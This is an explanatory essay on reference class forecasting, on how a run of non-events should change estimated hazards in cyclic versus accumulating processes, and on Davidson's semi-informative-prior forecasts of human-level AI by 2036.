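# Repeated cycles and accumulating thresholds as evidence about technological change

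## Reference classes and two kinds of historical record

People who forecast the effects of a new technology usually start from the effects of earlier ones. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), much of this reasoning, on both sides, is that people made the same prediction before and it did not come true. Those who expect AI to change little cite old warnings that machines would put most people out of work. Those who expect it to change a great deal cite critics who announced that AI progress was about to stall, shortly before the next systems improved on the last.

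The same statement can be true of both kinds of historical record but carry very different weight as evidence. When the history consists of separate episodes that each ended where they began, ten quiet episodes are ten samples of what such an episode does. Ten quiet steps in a single process that never returned to its start show that those steps were harmless, but they may show little about the eleventh.

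### Forecasting from past cases

The standard way to forecast from history is reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, called the reference class, and finds how often the outcome occurred in it. They then apply that frequency, called the base rate, to the current case.

The method comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns similar cases. An editor considering a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about how novels sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this neglect of distributional information leads people to underestimate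 how long projects take, an error they named the planning fallacy. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the method in three steps:

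1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

He illustrates the steps with a story of Kahneman's. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed 18 to 30 more months. One member then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team finished after eight years.

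The third step leaves room for what the forecaster knows about the case itself, and Kahneman and Tversky put a number on how much. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that the editor, shown two manuscripts, picks the better seller 80 percent of the time. Twice 0.8 minus 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well the editor's predictions track sales. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average to the guess:

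4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book, and one with perfect skill can keep the 12,000.

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that this method is limited when almost no relevant distribution exists. They called such problems "essentially unique" and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. They also granted that their procedure will hardly ever predict an outcome outside the range of those already seen. Their defence was that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptions will also label many ordinary cases exceptional. This is a good defence for a publisher, but it is weaker where one missed exception would do more harm than many false alarms.

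Another difficulty is finding enough cases for a reference class. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 similar projects. There are enough railways and bridges to meet that minimum, but too few economic changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Flyvbjerg also warns that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

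### One case, many base rates

Choosing the reference class is the step with the least guidance. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky offered no rule beyond using similar cases. But every case is similar to many others in many ways. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to several classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which class is right.

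*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) takes an example from the philosophical literature. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. The attendees included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he counts as an attendee, 10 percent if he counts as a Scout and 33 percent if he counts as a Canadian. Narrowing the class does not help, since Alfred is the only member of the class of Canadian Scouts.

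Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid. One of them must therefore belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred, so Alfred paid. A forecaster who tried to choose among the three percentages would have missed this, because the answer depended on how the groups overlapped.

AI raises the same problem with higher stakes. The question of whether it will lastingly raise the rate of economic growth can be put in three reference classes in turn.

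- **Consumer gadgets.** People bought them, got used to them and replaced them, and few left any mark on growth that an economist could find.
- **General-purpose technologies**, meaning technologies such as electricity that spread through most industries and keep improving. Here the typical outcome is a large change that takes decades.
- **Changes such as the industrial revolution.** Growth sped up and stayed faster.

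AI resembles each class in some way. People subscribe to chatbots the way they buy gadgets, firms in many industries use the same models, and some developers expect AI to take over much of the work of invention. The last class's base rate of 100 percent is misleading, because cases were included only if growth sped up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes one side as classing the expectation of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have an alleged success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson instead uses a class of perhaps four past jumps to a faster mode of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that such jumps came abruptly and that another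 may be near.

The reference class has only four members, and some critics would count fewer. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, Holtz objected that a model of this kind rested on just two transitions in all of human history, and that calling them "phase shifts" does not show that a law produces more of them. Ege Erdil replied that we can't simply assume present growth will continue forever, either. Any forecast about future transitions needs some model. Both points are right, so the base rate alone is weak evidence.

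A forecaster also cannot avoid the reference class problem by replacing frequencies with another interpretation of probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts each face their own version of it.

Making many forecasts does help. If two models disagree about which hospital patients will return within twelve weeks, the hospital can check which of those patients return, and at least one model will need repair. Roth and Tolbert show that two equally well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about a large share of the population. They do not claim this for a single forecast about one individual. Forecasting the long-run effect of AI on the economy is much closer to making a single forecast about Alfred than to making many forecasts about hospital patients.

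### What people mean by "outside view"

Forecasters often call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, wants people to drop both terms. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists what he had heard people call an outside view, including reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or crowds, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list of inside views. By his rough guess, only about 20 percent of uses of “outside view” involve a reference class.

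Reference class forecasting earned a good reputation through experiments and forecasting tournaments. He objects when people claim that reputation for hunches that nobody has tested in the same way. After a correction from Yudkowsky, he added analogy to the methods that need to be distinguished. An analogy may rest on a few loosely similar cases, while a reference class should have a larger sample and a closer match.

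The main reply to Kokotajlo is that most items on his list are still statistical reasoning. Deferring to experts relies on how often experts are right, dismissing a weird claim relies on how often weird claims are false, and extending a trend relies on how seldom long trends break off. None of these requires a theory of how the thing in question works. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post drew a similar line between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, and kept the old terms.

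The reply shows that the methods are related, but not that evidence for one is evidence for another, and on that point Kokotajlo has the better argument. The difference matters for the objection that "people said this before and it did not happen", because counting past outcomes and extending a trend can support opposite predictions. A count of quiet years suggests that the next year will be quiet too, even though the trend over the same years may show a quantity rising towards a limit.

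### Resets and accumulation

Forecasters who use a base rate assume, though they seldom say so, that the past cases and the new one are drawn from the same source. Whether this assumption holds depends on what happened between the cases.

A repeated-cycle record is a history of episodes in which the relevant conditions reset after each episode. Throws of a die are a simple example. The die doesn't change between throws, so if it is fair, the chance of a six on the eleventh throw is still one in six, even if the first ten throws produced none. If nobody knows whether the die is fair, those ten throws are evidence about whether it is.

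Experts do well with records of repeated cycles. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not show this overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to their repetitive work, in which similar conditions recur and forecasters learn the result a day later.

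A cumulative record is a history of one process whose driving quantity carries over from each episode to the next. Suppose someone puts a two-kilogram load on a shelf every morning and never takes one off. The driving quantity is the total weight on the shelf. If the predicted outcome is that the shelf collapses, ten mornings without a collapse are ten non-events, which are episodes or steps in which the predicted outcome did not occur. The shelf then holds 20 kilograms, and the eleventh load will bring the total to 22, a weight it has never carried.

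Now suppose the owner clears the shelf every evening. The shelf and the loads are the same as before, and the shelf has again held all ten times. But the eleventh load puts two kilograms on a shelf that has already carried two kilograms ten times. The same record is therefore much stronger evidence that the shelf will hold than it was when the loads accumulated.

The two shelves are enough to fix the remaining terms:

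- A **reset** is the return of a driving quantity to its starting value at the end of an episode, as when the owner clears the shelf.
- A **threshold** is a value of the driving quantity at which the outcome changes, here the weight at which the shelf gives way.
- A **tipping point** is a threshold past which the change feeds itself and is hard to reverse, as when one bracket tears out and throws its share of the weight onto the others.
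- The **hazard** is the chance that the outcome occurs in the next trial, given that it has not occurred yet, where a trial is the unit in which the forecaster counts chances, such as a throw, a year or a doubling of computing power.
- Cases are **exchangeable** if their order makes no difference to what they teach.

Not every threshold is a tipping point. A kitchen scale that beeps at five kilograms stops beeping when some of the flour comes off.

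The two kinds of record differ most clearly in exchangeability. Shuffling the results of ten throws, or of ten days on the cleared shelf, loses no information. For the filling shelf, however, most of the information is in the order. Once we know that the shelf held 20 kilograms on the tenth morning, the nine earlier mornings add nothing to what we know about its strength, unless repeated loading has weakened the wood.

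That one fact can still be quite informative. A shelf that holds 20 kilograms will probably hold 22, and its limit may be 200, or far more than the owner will ever put on it. Accumulation by itself does not prove danger. How much a record without failures should lower the estimated hazard depends on the size of the next step and on what the forecaster believed about the threshold beforehand.

Kahneman and Tversky faced a mild form of the problem when they considered a forecast of England's share of the world market in urban transport systems in 2000. The distribution they needed was of future market shares, so they suggested estimating it from England's present shares across different technologies, adjusted for the long-term trend in its trade.

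Real histories often mix the two kinds. In a technology boom, for instance, investment may collapse to where it began while the knowledge gained remains. Similarly, a commuter's car returns to the garage each evening with slightly less tread on its tyres. Five hundred safe trips come close to a repeated-cycle record for estimating the chance of a collision. But tyre wear accumulates over those trips, so checking the tread is more useful than counting safe trips for estimating the chance that a worn tyre will burst.

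## What a run of non-events shows

Four small models quantify how much a run of safe trials should change the hazard. In each model, the event has not yet occurred, and the forecaster wants to estimate the hazard for the next trial.

The same arithmetic serves all four. Write S(n) for the probability, judged before the start, that the first n trials pass quietly. The hazard after n non-events is then

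hazard = 1 − S(n + 1) ÷ S(n).

The hazard at a given trial is the probability that an event first occurs on that trial, given that it did not occur on any earlier one. Suppose that 50 of 100 equally likely histories get through ten trials without the event and 45 get through eleven. The event occurs on the eleventh trial in five of the 50 remaining histories, so the hazard there is 10 percent. *Exchangeability and the Law of Maturity* (Bonassi, Stern and colleagues, 2014) uses the same quantity to study streaks, with a success as the event.

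### A constant chance of unknown size

Someone may have weighted a die in any way, so nobody knows the chance of a six, though it is the same at every throw. A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before counting the evidence in question. Here the forecaster has a flat prior, which treats every chance of a six from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace works out what to expect in such a case, starting with an urn that holds two balls. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Either both balls are white or one is white and one is black. Two white draws were certain in the first case and had a 1/4 chance in the second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The chance of a third white draw is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

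Laplace let the unknown chance take any value from 0 to 1. Under his resulting rule of succession, an event that has happened n times in a row will happen again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the event is "nothing happened", the hazard after n non-events is the remaining probability, 1/(n + 2).

We can derive this without calculus by treating the unknown chance as a point picked at random between 0 and 1. Each trial picks another random point, and the outcome occurs if that point lands below the first one. For n trials to pass without the outcome, the first point must be the lowest of the n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so S(n) is 1/(n + 1), and the formula for the hazard gives 1/(n + 2).

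The forecaster's hazard for a six falls from 50 percent before the first throw to 8.3 percent after ten throws without a six and 4.5 percent after twenty. It falls even though the die stays the same, because each throw without a six makes it less likely that the die is weighted heavily towards six.

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. The rule assumes we know nothing except the count, and Laplace immediately added that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

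The flat prior also affects the result because it puts the chance of the outcome on the first trial at 50 percent. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejects that figure as implausibly high for the arrival of human-level AI. If a forecaster instead starts as if 98 trials had already passed without the outcome, the first-trial hazard is 1 in 100. Ten actual non-events then lower it to 1 in 110, a cut of about 9 percent, compared with five sixths under the flat prior.

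### A threshold somewhere in the next twenty steps

The shelf in the earlier example gains two kilograms every morning, and nobody ever clears it. Suppose the owner knows it will give way at some weight up to 40 kilograms, or twenty loads, and has no reason to think any one load is more likely than another to bring it down.

If a structure is certain to collapse under one of twenty loads, and each is equally likely to be the one, the first load has a 5 percent chance of causing the collapse. After ten safe loads, ten candidates remain, so the chance for the next load has doubled to 10 percent. After fifteen it is 20 percent, and after nineteen the next load is certain to cause the collapse.

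*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) takes an example of this reasoning from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon hides a pearl. Each empty bust raises the chance that the next one contains it, and the last bust is certain to. The paper also cites a critic of Holmes, who objected that a scientific observer would have been less sure of the deduction. Such an observer might start by giving it a 50 percent chance and would count every empty bust as evidence against it.

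The same objection applies to the shelf. The hazard climbs so steeply only because the owner is certain that the shelf has a limit and that it lies within 40 kilograms.

### A threshold that may not exist

Suppose instead that the owner thinks there is an even chance that the shelf has no limit within reach, because the builder may have used steel brackets that will hold anything a household could put on them. If there is a limit, it is again equally likely to be at any of the twenty loads.

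Forty equally likely tickets can represent the possibilities. Twenty are numbered, one for each load that might break the shelf, and twenty are blank, for the case in which it never breaks. Each morning that the shelf holds rules out one numbered ticket and none of the blanks.

- At the start, 20 of 40 tickets have numbers, so belief in a threshold is 50 percent. The first load holds one ticket of 40, a hazard of 2.5 percent.
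- After ten safe loads, 10 of 30 tickets have numbers. Belief has fallen to 33 percent, and the hazard has risen to 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent.
- After fifteen, 5 of 25 have numbers. Belief is down to 20 percent and the hazard is up to 4.0 percent.

With each step that passes without meeting the threshold, belief in it should fall and the chance of meeting it on the next step should rise. As the pile of tickets gets smaller, the numbered tickets together make up a smaller share of it, which lowers the belief, but each remaining one makes up a larger share, which raises the chance on the next step. Multiplying that chance by the number of steps left gives the belief, so ten steps at 3.3 percent make 33 percent, and five at 4.0 percent make 20 percent.

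Falk and colleagues give the general solution for a letter that may be in one of n drawers of a desk. If L is the initial belief that it is in the desk, then after i empty drawers

belief that it is in the desk = L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL),

chance that it is in the next drawer = L ÷ (n − iL).

Setting L to one half and n to 20 gives the numbers for the shelf. Their own example uses a desk with eight drawers and an 80 percent chance that the letter is in the desk. After four drawers turn out to be empty, that chance falls to 67 percent, while the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10 to 17 percent.

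The hazard can rise with each step even when every step was equally risky at the outset. In a Graham Greene story that the same chapter discusses, a rich host invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel. Five crackers contain a large cheque, and the sixth may contain a bomb. One guest rushes to go first, since the odds will never be so good again. If the chance that there is a bomb is one half, she faces a risk of 1 in 12, while the last guest faces a risk of 1 in 7 if the first five crackers are safe. Before the party, however, every place in the queue carries the same risk of 1 in 12. For the last guest, the chance that the first five crackers are safe is 7/12, and 7/12 × 1/7 is 1/12.

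People find this hard. When Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems of this type, only 12 said that the belief falls and the hazard rises, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. In two thirds of the answers, students held one quantity fixed. Some insisted that the letter was still 80 percent likely to be in the desk, however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent.

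Both mistakes are easy to make about history. After fifteen safe loads, the shelf's hazard is 4.0 percent. Someone who still believes in the threshold as firmly as at the start will divide 50 percent among the five remaining loads and get 10 percent. Someone who thinks each load is as risky as it ever was will say 2.5 percent.

Falk and her co-authors also tried a version in which the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see where else the letter might be. A third of a new group of 54 students solved it, but none of the 54 solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus immediately afterwards. These were students doing puzzles, but if they did not apply the method from the desk problem to the bus problem, people may also fail to apply it to an argument about technology.

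Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who can invest in many projects, at most one of which can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until the innovation turns up, even though it may never do so. The drawers example suggests that this can be sensible because each failure, while making it less likely that there is anything to find, improves the odds on each project still untried.

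### A threshold on an unknown scale

In both shelf models, the owner knew that any limit within reach lay within 40 kilograms. Someone who knows nothing about shelves might not know whether the limit should be measured in kilograms or tonnes. One way to express that ignorance is to set the probability that the threshold lies beyond step n at 1/(n + 1). The probability is then 1/2 for the first step, 1/11 for the tenth and 1/12 for the eleventh.

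After ten safe steps, the chance of getting through the eleventh is 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12, so the hazard is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. After twenty safe steps, the hazard is 1/22, or 4.5 percent. The weighted die has the same hazard after a run of non-events of any length.

| Model | Start | After 10 safe steps | After 15 | After 19 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unknown chance, flat prior: hazard | 50% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
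| Threshold certain to lie within 20 steps: hazard | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% | model refuted |
| Threshold within 20 steps or none at all: hazard | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| The same model: belief that a threshold exists | 50% | 33% | 20% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Threshold on an unknown scale: hazard | 50% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Accumulation does not by itself make the hazard rise. The shelf whose limit is on an unknown scale accumulates weight just as the other shelves do, and each load brings it to a weight it has never held before. But the longer it holds, the larger the scale of its limit probably is, so its hazard falls with each morning it survives.

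A threshold model can match any model of repeated trials, not just the die. Let S(n) be the probability, under the repeated-trials model, that the first n trials pass without the event. If a single threshold lies beyond step n with probability S(n) for every n, the two models give the same hazard after any run of non-events. Nobody can therefore tell from a quiet record alone whether the process resets each time or is moving towards a limit.

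A run of non-events can still rule out particular thresholds. For example, twenty safe loads rule out a limit of 40 kilograms or less, but not one of 50.

A low hazard per step can still add up to a large risk over many steps, and whether the hazard is rising or falling is a poor guide to the size of that total risk. For both the die and the shelf whose limit has an unknown scale, ten quiet trials leave an even chance that the outcome occurs within the next eleven, and a hundred leave an even chance that it occurs within the next 101. For the shelf that may have no limit, the hazard is rising after ten safe loads, but the chance of a collapse within the next ten is only 33 percent.

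### When the order makes no difference

Exchangeability is a more exact way to describe when past cases are reassuring. A sequence of results is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. For example, a forecaster who treats three throws of a die as exchangeable thinks that a single six is equally likely to come first, second or third.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Throws of a die whose weighting is unknown are exchangeable but not independent, because each result changes what the forecaster expects of the next.

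Exchangeability is central to the work of Bruno de Finetti, whose best-known essay on probability appeared in English as *Foresight* (1992). By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who regards a sequence as exchangeable, even if it continues forever, must reason as if each trial had the same fixed but unknown chance, with some prior over that chance. So a forecaster who regards past episodes and all future ones as exchangeable has accepted Laplace's model, apart from the flat prior.

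O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, finds that the values in an exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated, and that in the usual Bayesian models they are positively correlated. A non-event therefore either lowers the chance of the event on the next trial or leaves it unchanged. To that extent, it is reasonable to argue that something is less likely to happen because it did not happen last time.

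De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that can continue for ever. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and nineteen white ones, and they are drawn without replacement. The red ball is equally likely to come at any of the twenty draws, so the draws are exchangeable. But each white ball drawn makes red more likely on the next draw, with the same probabilities as for the shelf that must fail within twenty loads. The theorem doesn't apply because there can be no twenty-first draw.

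Bonassi and colleagues analyse such finite sequences in general and find two opposing effects. Drawing without replacement uses up the quiet outcomes, which raises the hazard. But a quiet run also suggests that there were probably fewer eventful outcomes to begin with, which lowers it. The prior over that initial number determines which effect is stronger. The hazard rises if the forecaster is fairly sure of the number and falls if it could be almost anything. Under a prior between these two, the effects cancel and past outcomes leave the hazard unchanged. One of their examples is a company that gives away prizes from a fixed budget, where a run of losing tickets leaves more of the money for the remaining tickets.

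Whether a record is exchangeable also depends on what the forecaster writes down. A daily list of whether the filling shelf still stands is not exchangeable. But if the owner notes only which load brings it down, and thinks each of the twenty loads is equally likely to do so, the order makes no difference beforehand. The forecaster therefore has to ask both whether the cases are exchangeable and whether the sequence could go on indefinitely without using something up.

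A series of separate episodes is evidence about the next one only if something relevant stays the same from one to another. Resets do not guarantee this. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace considers a game in which the players change the coin before every throw. If each change leaves them as ignorant as before, he says, it would be absurd to take past throws into account when judging the next one.

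Some people expect a quiet run to end simply because it has gone on for so long. Psychologists usually treat this as a mistake, the gambler's fallacy, but *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* argues that it can be reasonable. If people do not know what causes the results, and the trials are in fact independent, the evidence leads them to drop hypotheses that predict streaks sooner than those that predict alternation. For a time, most of them will then expect too many reversals. Their forecast is still wrong, because in that model the next result is independent of the last.

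### Evidence that both readings predicted

If a quiet record fits both readings, something else has to decide between them. The general principle is Laplace's too: each possible cause of an event gains credibility in proportion to how probable it made the event. In modern terms,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one reading divided by its probability on the other.

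Ten non-events had a probability of 1/11 under both the weighted die and the shelf of unknown scale, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A forecaster who started at 70 to 30 in favour of the die is still at 70 to 30 after ten non-events, and after a thousand. The non-events therefore favour neither reading, and someone who cites them for one side is restating their initial opinion.

Other pairs of readings do predict different things. If a threshold was certain to lie within twenty steps, ten quiet steps had a probability of 1/2. That is 5.5 times their probability under the die with a flat prior, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 85 percent sure of the threshold. The quiet record supports the alarming reading because a forecaster with a flat prior would have expected a six long before. If the die's prior instead starts at 1 in 100, ten quiet throws had a probability of about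 91 percent, and the record favours the die by 1.8 to 1. The direction of the evidence depends on how likely trouble was in the first ten steps under each reading.

A different type of observation is usually more useful than another step in which nothing happens. The shelf's owner could look for cracks around the brackets. Suppose a shelf close to its limit has an 80 percent chance of showing cracks and a shelf far from its limit has a 10 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 8, so if the odds that the shelf is close to its limit were even, finding cracks raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. The owner learns more from one look than from ten more mornings on which the shelf was expected to hold whether or not it was close to its limit.

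It helps most to know the mechanism, which for the shelf is whether anyone clears it in the evening. If the pile keeps growing, the owner also needs to know the range in which the limit could lie and how much weight is already on the shelf. If the limit is equally likely to be at any of a hundred loads instead of twenty, ten safe loads raise the hazard only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, too little to matter. If the limit is somewhere within 40 kilograms, the next 2-kilogram load has a 10 percent chance of bringing down a shelf that holds 20 kilograms and is certain to bring down one that holds 38.

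## What counts as one attempt at human-level AI

AI research doesn't divide into obvious trials the way rolls of a die do, or loads added to a shelf each morning. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched the field, and by 2020 nobody had succeeded. To use that record, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one attempt. The record could be treated as 64 failed years, a much larger number of failed researcher-years, or a long series of increases in computing power that did not produce human-level AI. The choice can change the forecast severalfold.

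### The record of predictions

People have been forecasting human-level AI for as long as they have been working on it, and a standing joke is that it is always about twenty years away. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) trace the practice to the Dartmouth workshop, where attendees answered a poll about future progress. They count twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. Citing a 2015 analysis by Armstrong and colleagues, they judge that most past forecasts were not very effective.

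One exception is a 1995 textbook in which Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the prediction worked because chess has an accepted measure of skill, which human-level intelligence lacks.

Repeating "twenty years" is not a mistake in itself. If the chance of success were known to be 3.4 percent every year, the chance of success within the next twenty years would always be about even, however many years had already passed. But 64 years without success would then have had a probability of only 11 percent, so the record to 2020 is fair evidence that 3.4 percent was too high.

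Counting each missed prediction as a failed trial would be wrong. If fifty people predict AGI for the same year and it does not arrive, there are fifty wrong forecasts but only one more year without AGI. A long list of wrong forecasts is evidence about forecasters, and it may show only that many of them were writing at the same time.

Recent forecasts don't fit the joke well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power now give central dates in the 2030s. Their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, comes from the US research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that they cite, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A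 survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24.

These dates are fragile. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. They add that too few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates to check how well calibrated they are.

### Davidson's four inputs

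Davidson wrote his 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy to find out what forecast the record of failure alone supports. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

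The answer depends on four inputs.

- **The first-trial probability** is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how easy AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how quickly failures lower that chance. It works as if the forecaster had already seen some imaginary results before the real ones began. With one virtual success, 100 failures lower a chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With ten, they lower it only to 1 in 110.
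- **The start of the regime** is the date before which failures say very little about later chances. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- **The definition of a trial** may be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, as Davidson usually assumes, then after n failures

chance of success within the next m trials = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m).

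Laplace's rule of succession is the case where N is 2. After 64 failed yearly attempts, it gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20 percent, that human-level AI will be developed in the next 16 years, by 2036.

This figure depends on a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial, which Davidson rejects. By Laplace's rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should also have expected a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years, yet ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Under the rule, only the failures so far count as a reason for doubt, but there was already good reason for doubt at the start.

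The rule's forecast also depends on the length chosen for a trial, even when nothing else changes. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83 percent. If it lasts a month, the chance is over 99 percent. Davidson avoids this by choosing the trial length and the first-trial probability together. A forecaster might decide, for example, that the first twenty years had a 10 percent chance of success. Monthly and yearly trials then give practically the same forecast, because a monthly trial gets a smaller first-trial probability than a yearly one.

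### How much 64 failures matter

When a trial is one year, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1 in 300, and the formula gives a probability of 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, for human-level AI by 2036. Comparing this with the chance the same forecaster would have given to the first 16 years of research shows how much of the low figure comes from the failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
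|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures sharply lower the estimate of anyone who began with Laplace's optimism. They barely change the estimate of someone who began at 1 in 1,000, because that person already expected 64 years without success. Davidson therefore concludes that past failure is weak evidence for a low probability. In his framework, a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 has to come mostly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the failures since 1956.

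The failure to build AGI so far lowers the forecast more if AGI might be impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent belief that it is impossible. If the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of success, that belief rises only to 23 percent by 2020. If the chance was 1 in 10, the belief rises to 67 percent, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.9 percent, compared with 18 percent if AGI is assumed to be possible. Someone who expected AGI to be easy if it was possible should now doubt that it is possible.

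### Counting years, researchers or computing power

So far each year has counted equally, although far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second definition counts each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one trial. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success instead, and the field grew exponentially, the probability of success would peak sharply after a certain number of decades. He thinks we don't know enough to justify such a specific prediction.

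To carry over his estimate of 1 in 300 a year, he needs a normal rate of growth. US research as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, so he sets the new first-trial probability to reproduce the old forecast if AI research had grown at that rate. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. At that pace, one calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a normal year. The 64 failed years then count as 160, and the 16 years to come count as 40:

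40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40) = 8 percent.

Faster growth adds both past failures, which lower the forecast, and future chances, which raise it. The forecast rises here because the forecaster began with a low estimate that failures do little to reduce, while each extra future chance adds almost its full probability. Under Laplace's rule the forecast would not rise, since 40 ÷ 201 is still 20 percent.

Under the third definition, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson again has to convert this into research, and he bases the conversion on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. It found that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings in efficiency, during a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats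 five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research.

At that rate, the growth in computing from one dollar's worth in 1956 to the amount used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, equals roughly 190 normal years of research. Growth to 2036 would add about 37 more years if the largest project then spends $100 million on computing, or 69 if it spends $100 billion. The resulting forecasts for human-level AI by 2036 are 7 and 12 percent, and Davidson's central figure from this method is about 10 percent.

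His published central estimate for computing is higher, at 15 percent.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

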